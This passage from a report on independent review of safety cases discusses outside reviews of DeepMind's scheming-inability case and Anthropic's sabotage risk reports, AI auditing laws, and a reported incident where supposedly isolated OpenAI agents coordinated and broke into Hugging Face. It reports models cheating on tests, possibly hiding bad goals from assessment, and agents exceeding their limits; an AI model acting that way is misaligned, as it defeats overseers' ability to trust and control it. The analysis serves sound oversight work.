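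The two reviewers shared few findings. They had only 4 in common in the case about vertical distance, but that figure overstates their disagreement. The case repeated one bad inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few instances while reviewer B marked every one. The airspace case has no known problem of this kind, and the reviewers still shared only 4 findings. They found 10 and 8 fallacies in it, so the two-reviewer formula estimates a total of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, and they may have missed about 6 in two pages.

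The reviewers understood logic but were not experts in aviation or nuclear waste, and they judged the arguments, not the safety of the systems. Some of the fallacies may have been harmless. Nobody knew how many fallacies the documents contained, so the study can't show what share a reviewer finds. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether their list of 33 common fallacies would help reviewers.

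Software inspection is easier to study because researchers can use documents whose faults they already know. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, asked graduate students to look for faults in descriptions of what a program should do. Some students received a procedure for finding one class of fault, and their teams found roughly a third more faults than teams that used a general checklist or no set method. The checklist was no better than no set method. Meetings to pool the students' findings produced no net gain, because the teams lost about as many faults as they discovered.

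The results come from students reading software requirements, who differ from nuclear engineers reading a safety case, but they suggest two easy improvements. A review team could give each member a different kind of fault to look for, such as hazards from ageing equipment or mistakes in statistics. It could also keep everyone's original list, so that findings nobody mentions at the meeting aren't lost.

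A review can also complete every step without teaching anyone anything. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety work that reassures people without giving them real information about whether the system is safe. The paper illustrates this with historical cases, which can't show how common it is. QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case is a clear example, since nobody could learn about the aircraft from an adviser who had not read the reports. A less obvious example would be a glovebox review that produced 60 comments on wording and left everyone as confident in the arm as before.

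A safety case may be good enough to approve without changes, but the review is useful only if it could have changed someone's mind. Before the review begins, the site's managers could write down how confident they are in each main claim and what finding would make them delay using the arm. If they can't think of such a finding, they will probably use the arm whatever the reviewer says.

### Language models that look for defeaters

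Several groups have tried to speed up review with large language models. In an early trial, *CoDefeater* (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to find defeaters in two real safety arguments and compared its answers with defeaters people had already identified. The paper reports some success without giving the model any examples, but calls the results preliminary and recommends that a person work alongside the model.

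It is hard to tell whether an AI-generated defeater is any good. Rohlinger and colleagues studied 171 defeaters that an AI system had produced for a car's cruise control and for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what was wrong, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

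The lowest score, for the reasons given in the cruise-control defeaters, makes the experts' agreement look worse than it was. They gave the same score 56% of the time, but both gave most of the reasons the top score, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, which pushes kappa to zero. Still, the figures are a problem for anyone who wants to automate the scoring. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on the defeaters that the experts had agreed about, and it matched human scores fairly well. But such a program learns to predict which defeaters experts like rather than which ones point to a real danger.

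Yu and colleagues produced 960 reviews by having four models review four safety and assurance cases. One of their assessors scored the reviews for usefulness, with 1 as the best. When the models looked for defeaters and other criticisms, their average scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.55 with a simple request, and from 2.7 to 3.55 with step-by-step instructions. One model correctly identified that nothing supported a claim about preventing overdoses from a drug pump. Another made the same criticism of a second claim that did have support, apparently because both claims had the same label. The models also criticised documents they had not been given. Their judgements of the cases' quality agreed about as often as chance would predict.

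The models in this study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But even a better model could only guess that the glovebox operators rest their hands on the back wall, unless someone supplied that information. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite the safety researcher Patrick Graydon's doubt that a general search for defeaters can replace proper safety analysis. A language model seems most useful as an extra check that covers every page without tiring, and the human reviewers should check each of its suggestions against the evidence.

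### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that the problem begins before any review, because asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to spend their effort looking for ways the system could cause harm. She was also among the critics who saw little evidence that safety cases worked.

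Reviewers can challenge a safety argument more aggressively than its authors do. Kelly's review method, which Yu and colleagues describe, starts with understanding the argument and checking its form, and ends with trying to defeat it. Barrett and colleagues adopted Leveson's attitude when they tried to defeat an argument. But review only partly makes up for the authors' bias, because reviewers usually have much less time than the authors and know less about the system. They may also find a hazard, such as a robot arm trapping someone's hand, only after the site has bought the arm.

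Supporters of safety cases can also say that other methods suffer from the same bias. A team that wants its design approved can run a careless hazard search even if nobody later writes a safety case. A written argument at least gives an outsider specific claims to challenge. The glovebox reviewer could show that the claimed miss rate was unsupported because the authors had stated a number and cited the trials behind it. If they had reported only that the system had passed its tests, she might never have learned that it needed ten times as many trials.

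Leveson's objection is strongest when writing the safety case replaces the search for hazards, as it largely did for the glovebox. That safety case had a detailed argument about the camera, but no operators took part in the Hazop. A site could follow much of what Leveson recommends by searching properly for hazards first and changing the design in response, and still write a safety case afterwards. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on similar systems, so the disagreement rests mostly on accidents and professional experience.

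## Outside reviews of frontier AI safety claims so far

Very few outsiders have published a full review of an AI company's safety argument. When Barrett and his colleagues wrote *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026, the closest work they knew of was by METR, a nonprofit research organisation that had written two reviews of reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR has since reviewed part of another Anthropic report and assessed four companies itself.

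### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do such harm. The model would also need at least basic situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances well enough to act on them. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini did badly in tests of these abilities. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument.

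Six people did the review, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Most belonged to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and the others came from City St George's, University of London, and the AI safety group SaferAI. The acknowledgements name no funder. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on what DeepMind had published.

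Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped write the defence standard that created the auditor's role. He also helped develop Assurance 2.0, the framework the team used, and one aim of the review was to show that outsiders could apply it to AI. He therefore had a professional interest in finding the framework useful, though this gave him no reason to favour DeepMind.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case. In another paper it had said that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that DeepMind still had to say what scale of harm its case covered. They adopted their own threshold: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

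DeepMind also gave no model of the system or its setting. The reviewers drew their own, with eleven components, including the tools the AI could use, its memory, its monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself. The safety case was for "internal deployment", which might mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

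The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide about deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Many of the gaps would matter much less in an exploratory paper, so their criticism depends partly on how DeepMind used the safety case.

DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one task involving a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave real support to DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. Overall, the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly at these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

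Some of the literature DeepMind cited also gave weaker support than it suggested. DeepMind cited two sources as evidence of an expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also discusses failures that don't require it.

**Counter-examples.** DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They offered two examples against it:

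- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike issued a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more.
- In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

Neither incident required anyone to hide anything. In both, a single bad change got past the ordinary controls.

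CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, but DeepMind worded its assumption to cover anyone under ordinary oversight, so CrowdStrike shows that the assumption is false as worded. DeepMind could reply that its argument was about deliberate harm, and that a saboteur would have to hide their intentions.

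**Counter-cases.** The team then developed three counter-cases against the parts of the argument that mattered most:

- DeepMind could not rely on tests of behaviour to show that the model lacked dangerous abilities. The tests covered too little, DeepMind had not shown that the model was doing its best in them, and it offered almost no other kind of evidence.
- DeepMind could not rely on human oversight without saying who would oversee the model and how. It also had not shown that oversight designed for employees would work for software that produces far more, far faster.
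- DeepMind could not rely on evidence about the product alone. It also needed to show that it controlled changes to the model, protected its testing equipment, had people with the authority to stop a deployment, and employed competent safety staff.

The first counter-case sets a very high standard. The reviewers say that systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take about three billion trials without a failure. The reviewers accept that no known method can do this by testing alone, even for conventional systems, so the objection would apply to any AI company that relied on behavioural tests, however good.

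### What helped the DeepMind reviewers, and what didn't

The structured method may have added less than the length of the review suggests. At the start, each member read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, these lists already contained many of the problems the team then spent six weeks working out in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of these problems. A company with only a week for a review might get much of the benefit by asking several experienced people to read the case separately.

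Barrett and colleagues got the least from confirmation theory, a way of weighing evidence. For each claim, two team members asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded this in words instead of numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The team said the exercise made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they called its outputs "not directly useful" and suggest trying it only if there is time. They also decided against assessing confidence in the main claim, because they saw little point while the argument had so many unresolved doubts.

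The team acknowledged other limits. It completed only one round of what should be an exchange with the developer, and some members had never worked on a safety case. It didn't have time to develop some early doubts, such as whether DeepMind was wrong to assume that a model either can scheme or can't. It also had little contact with DeepMind, so it spent weeks reconstructing missing information that it could otherwise have requested by sending the case back early.

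The reviewers describe the gaps as typical of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. They report no changes that DeepMind made in response. Changes to this particular case would have had limited use by the time the review came out, because DeepMind's paper first appeared in May 2025 and was meant to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, which had already passed.

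### METR's money

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its supporters include charitable foundations and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR also takes no compensation for its risk assessments, which include its reviews of developers' reports.

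METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier forum post that METR was open to such donations if the employees were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding.

However, METR accepts extensive free use of companies' models, for its research as well as its reviews. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, since a company could withdraw it after a harsh review. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove. On money alone, METR is still closer to the strict requirement than a nuclear peer reviewer paid by the licensee or a defence auditor hired by the project.

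### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report on 28 October 2025 with a review by its own staff and an outside review by METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

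METR spent about ten weeks on the review. It read the unredacted report, the draft internal review and some sample data from Anthropic's tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, and asked the company whether each was true and why.

The checklist led to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic was using that reasoning as evidence of what the model was doing, and such evidence is less trustworthy if training has discouraged the model from writing certain things. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone reading only the finished document would have had no reason to question the original answer.

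METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one such interview by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a whole company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into different models.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreements were about how much the evidence proved:

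- Anthropic put too much weight on the absence of bad intentions in the model's written reasoning.
- It was too confident that its tests still worked if the model recognised them as tests.
- For some of the nine routes to harm in its report, it did not explain how it had judged their difficulty for the model.

METR's earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the published version. Some of the 12 published issues were new, so Anthropic's revisions and answers must have resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

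METR commented on drafts, so like any reviewer who does this, it was judging text it had helped to shape. A few of its staff had already commented informally before the official review began. For its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR addressed this by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed it much faster. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, METR sent its comments two weeks later, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, says METR asked for more information on over two dozen points. METR also saw the five passages Anthropic had cut from the public report.

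METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

In its own tests, METR found 19 runs where Opus 4.6 had cheated and 5 where its predecessor had. METR warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way.

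METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and reported that none thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after a follow-up.

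METR pointed out that Anthropic's follow-up could have put pressure on the five respondents, although they may have misunderstood the original question. It also pointed out that Anthropic's wording overstated the result. If Anthropic queried only the unwelcome answers, it would also have missed any mistakes in the other eleven.

METR dropped or downgraded several objections because of information Anthropic gave it privately. Readers can't check this information, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

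Anthropic's revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the final version. METR (2026) nevertheless advises readers to use its review of the original draft. It also says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use such evidence, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model.

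### A right answer with inadequate evidence

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report on automated research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic had again cited a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research.

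METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports since release that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR anticipated Anthropic's changes but still found the support inadequate.

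METR was right to judge the model's safety separately from the quality of the argument. If a board heard only that METR agreed with the conclusion, it might let the company use the same survey for a more capable model, for which the survey's answer could be wrong.

METR's three reviews all accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion. This could be because Anthropic was right each time, or because METR was reluctant to lose its access. The May review was severe, which counts against the second explanation, but three reviews of one company are too few to rule it out.

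### Who controlled publication

A nondisclosure agreement required METR to let Anthropic check METR's October 2025 review before publication. They had an informal understanding that the check was to protect confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had a general power to veto publication of the March 2026 review. METR rephrased its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said this did not affect its main conclusions. It wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

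A veto matters even if a company never uses it, because readers of the published reviews can't know whether the company has blocked a harsher one. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

METR had more control over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and METR wrote a private report for each company. METR (2026) said that the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence it disclosed, but had no editorial control. It also said that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its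 conclusions. But METR wrote this assessment itself, so somebody else would need to review it.

### More access, and optional review

METR has also tried working inside a company. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to accept embedded evaluators, whose role would be similar.

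Reviewers can also examine a company's methods for testing risk. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on how OpenAI had tested the risks of its gpt-oss models, together with OpenAI's follow-up. Reviewing methods is a narrower task than judging a safety case, but it can improve the evidence that a later case relies on.

Not every Anthropic report had an outside review. According to the commentator's newsletter *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could request a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. The commentator thought the trust should request one next time. If reviews happen only on request, they are least likely when the people who can request them see no problem.

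### Investigations after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each published a report on the incident. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

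These reports have more in common with the RAF's Board of Inquiry into the loss of XV230 than with a safety case review. The investigators already knew that something had gone wrong, so they didn't have to argue about whether it could. But explaining one failure does not show whether the rest of the safety arrangements were adequate. The reports are most useful to later reviewers for the false assumptions they identify, starting with the assumption that the agents were isolated. Reviewers of the next such test should ask for evidence that its agents are isolated.

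### How the reviews compare on independence

The table leaves out the incident investigations. All the reviewers came from outside the companies and shared no manager with the people they assessed. The reviews of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came out after those models were in use. The reviewers therefore faced no pressure from a release date, but their reviews were too late to stop the releases.

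| Subject and date of review | Part in producing the case | Money and gifts | Scope and access | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, April 2026 | None | No funder named | Reviewers chose the scope but had mainly public documents | Reviewers, after giving DeepMind a chance to comment |
| Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotage report, October 2025 | Informal comments on early drafts, then formal comments that led to revisions | No fee, but free model use | Anthropic's report, with internal data and one check interview | Anthropic checked the review and changed nothing |
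| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Comments that led to revisions | No fee, but free model use | Anthropic's report, with the redacted passages and private answers | Anthropic could veto it; reviewers reworded one minor issue |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | Comments, with revisions expected | No fee, but free model use | One section of a report, with some non-public material | Reviewers published an original and an updated version |
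| Agents inside four companies, February to March 2026 | Reviewers wrote the assessment themselves | No fee, but free model use | Internal models and non-public evidence | Companies could withhold their own evidence but not edit the text |

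## Laws and proposals on the independence of AI assessors

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire a third-party auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first American state to do so. This requirement is stricter than the British nuclear licence conditions, which don't require a peer reviewer to be a third party. But the auditor mainly has to check whether the company has complied with the law, and a company can comply without showing that its AI is safe enough. The other laws and agreements on AI assessors leave more to the companies.

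### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if its group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

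The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. The state will not keep a list of approved firms, so each developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent enough.

Under the Act, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or make the fee depend on the results. A developer could not buy shares in a small audit firm and then hire it. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. The term can hardly include the hope of repeat work, because an auditor who wanted next year's contract could then never accept this year's. Other ties are harder to classify. For example, an accounting firm might earn fees by installing a developer's models in its clients' offices. It would own no part of the developer, but it could lose customers if its audit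 were damaging.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor and can keep the same one indefinitely. Plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors before the trial there, although they had to change them every three years. The Illinois auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit team, but the Act doesn't require anyone with a conflict to leave it.

The auditor's report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, to protect things such as trade secrets or national security, and must explain them as far as it safely can. The audit clause gives officials no right to the full report.

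The auditor mainly checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, so the audit covers process more than substance. For example, a company's framework might allow it to release a model that helps with fewer than 1 in 10 test requests about biological weapons. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the tests and met its limit, but if she thinks 1 in 10 is far too many, the Act gives her no obvious way to fail the company.

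If a company has announced that its model poses very little risk, an auditor could reasonably ask to see the evidence, because the duties she audits include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so she would need to find more than a weak argument to show a breach.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. An unfavourable audit would probably cost such a company more by putting off customers and investors, though the size of that loss depends on how much of the report they can read.

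### California

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither obliges any company to have an audit.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law without registering. Registration works more like a public directory than a licence. Auditors describe their services, their methods and any certificates they hold, and the state says prominently that it does not endorse them. They must then follow these rules on independence:

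- The auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count by itself.
- The auditor may not assess anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company until their part in it is over.
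- Nobody may work on the audit if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job at the company with material responsibility for its subject.

The first rule would probably apply to the accounting firm that installs a developer's models, because the rule covers business relationships. Legislators weakened other parts of the bill. An earlier version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, barred any financial interest in the company apart from payment for the audit, but the final law bars only interests that seem likely to affect the auditor's judgement. Earlier versions also made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The final law lets an auditor apply for a job there days after signing the report, and her plan to do so may affect what she writes.

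Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules automatically if they follow their own profession's standards. This saves them from having to follow two sets of rules, but it relies on the profession whose independence Moore and colleagues questioned.

The auditor gives the report to the company that commissioned it, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The report must at least list any serious gaps in evidence or access, and any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess. A board reading this list would learn, for example, if the auditor never saw how the company monitors its own use of a model.

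SB 813 creates a second, optional status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, and it must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge market rates but bars fees that depend on the result. They must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company they assess. Each year they report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. The law doesn't require them to publish their assessments.

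An early version of the bill told courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when it hurt someone, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change gives companies less reason to volunteer, but it also gives them less reason to look for a lenient certifier, which would have been a strong temptation for a developer that expected a certificate to save it $100 million in lawsuits.

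### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign this chapter must have independent external evaluators test their models.

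There are two exemptions. A company does not need an outside evaluator if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by benchmark performance. This is reasonable for a small update, but two models with similar scores can behave differently once a company gives one of them access to its internal systems. The company is also exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Some such exemption is probably necessary while assessors are scarce, but a company that wanted to avoid outside evaluation would have little reason to search hard for one.

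The code calls for these outsiders to test the model. The DeepMind review found that tests can be sound within their scope and still give weak support to a safety argument, so someone independent would also need to read that argument.

The UK has no equivalent duty. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for building a profession of AI assessors. It proposes a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with certification or registration to follow. The guidance for British safety assessors already contains most of the rules on independence that the code would need, including rules on advising clients and declaring conflicts.

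### The White House accord and other federal plans

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

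According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor's job is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The accord does not require the auditor to assess whether those controls are enough, and it bars no particular financial ties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves.

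The board committee is the best part of the arrangement. It receives the outside auditor's findings and has to make sure the company fixes the problems, so the managers responsible for a release date can't keep an unwelcome report to themselves. The accord would be stronger if the committee also chose the auditor and made it public if the auditor left early.

The federal government has its own framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The government had not published it by 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell who may do the reviews or which conflicts of interest would disqualify a reviewer.

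The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a part on independent verification. If Congress passed something like it, developers might be able to follow the federal rules instead of the Illinois ones. Illinois allows this only if the federal rules require audits at least roughly as strict as its own, so the voluntary accord does not seem to qualify.

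### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator hears informal news that an annual auditor would miss. She also eats lunch with the people she assesses, and may start to consider a permanent job there. Her independence depends largely on who pays her, whether the company can remove her, and what she can publish without its permission. It would be sensible for a second assessor who has never worked inside the company to judge the finished safety case.

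### The frontier auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan for a private auditing industry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its decisions about safety and the models it uses only internally. Their measures on independence go beyond any of the new laws:

- Auditors and companies would have to disclose their financial relationships.
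- Auditors would work on standard contract terms, to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People would have to wait before moving from an AI company to an auditor, or the other way.
- Researchers and policymakers would urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Standard terms could prevent a company from demanding a veto over publication, like the one Anthropic held over METR's March 2026 review, but the company could still choose the auditor with the most lenient reputation. To prevent that, someone else would have to choose the auditor or at least limit the company's options.

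The proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. The first level matches the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says. The second requires more access and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

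They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Developers judge their own auditors' competence under the Illinois law, and the new body would help with that weakness. In the incentive condition, it could raise both the chance that somebody traces a missed fault to the auditor and how much the auditor loses when they do.

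Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain work if audits became compulsory, such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. This is a reason to look carefully at how much auditing they recommend, but it gives them no obvious reason to recommend strict conflict-of-interest rules, which would apply to their own employers.

### Risk cases

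Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a separate team of outside experts write a "risk case" against each system. Unlike a counter-case, it has to show that the system is too dangerous. To write a risk case about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, the team would need to test the model, study the company's safeguards and estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

Having a separate team write a risk case would be expensive. It would also create a new set of advocates, who may come to believe their side as sincerely as the developer's engineers believe theirs. Clymer and colleagues suggested paying the team a flat fee from public money, which would remove most of the financial reason to exaggerate but not this bias. The team should therefore not decide whether the company can release the system.

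None of the laws above requires a risk case. The assessor could instead spend a fixed share of the review building a counter-case, which would cost less and might be enough for most systems. Regulators could then pay for a full risk case when the possible harm is very large or the first assessor has serious doubts.

### Whether there are enough assessors

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the Illinois law requires. That looks like barely enough time, since Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred specialists in total.

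A rough calculation makes it look less hopeless. Suppose six companies each release four major models a year. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, but it covered one kind of risk and mostly used public documents, so suppose that a full review takes ten times as much work:

6 × 4 × 40 = 960 person-months a year

That is 80 people working full time. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the total number of specialists is not the main problem. Many know only one kind of risk, have recently worked for a developer, or already have other jobs. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further.

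Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia and use subcontractors. This would let a biologist, a security engineer and a safety assessor from another industry work on the same review. It should also make strict independence rules easier to meet, since a team needs only one person with each skill and can leave out anyone with a conflict of interest.

### Secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information private. A thief could copy a stolen model, and a detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone make one. Assessors who work for several companies could leak one company's trade secrets to another.

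Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. An AI company could show its most sensitive records to a few members of the audit team at its own offices.

The Illinois Act follows this approach, but it lets a developer forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, which could damage the review. To check a claim about a model's safeguards, she might have to compare a paragraph in one document with a table in another and a log file from three months earlier. She could easily miss a contradiction if she had to do this from memory, and she could not later show another assessor how she had reached her conclusion. It would be better to let her take notes and have the company store them securely on its premises, where she could consult them but managers could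 not read or delete them.

### Reviews that take longer than releases

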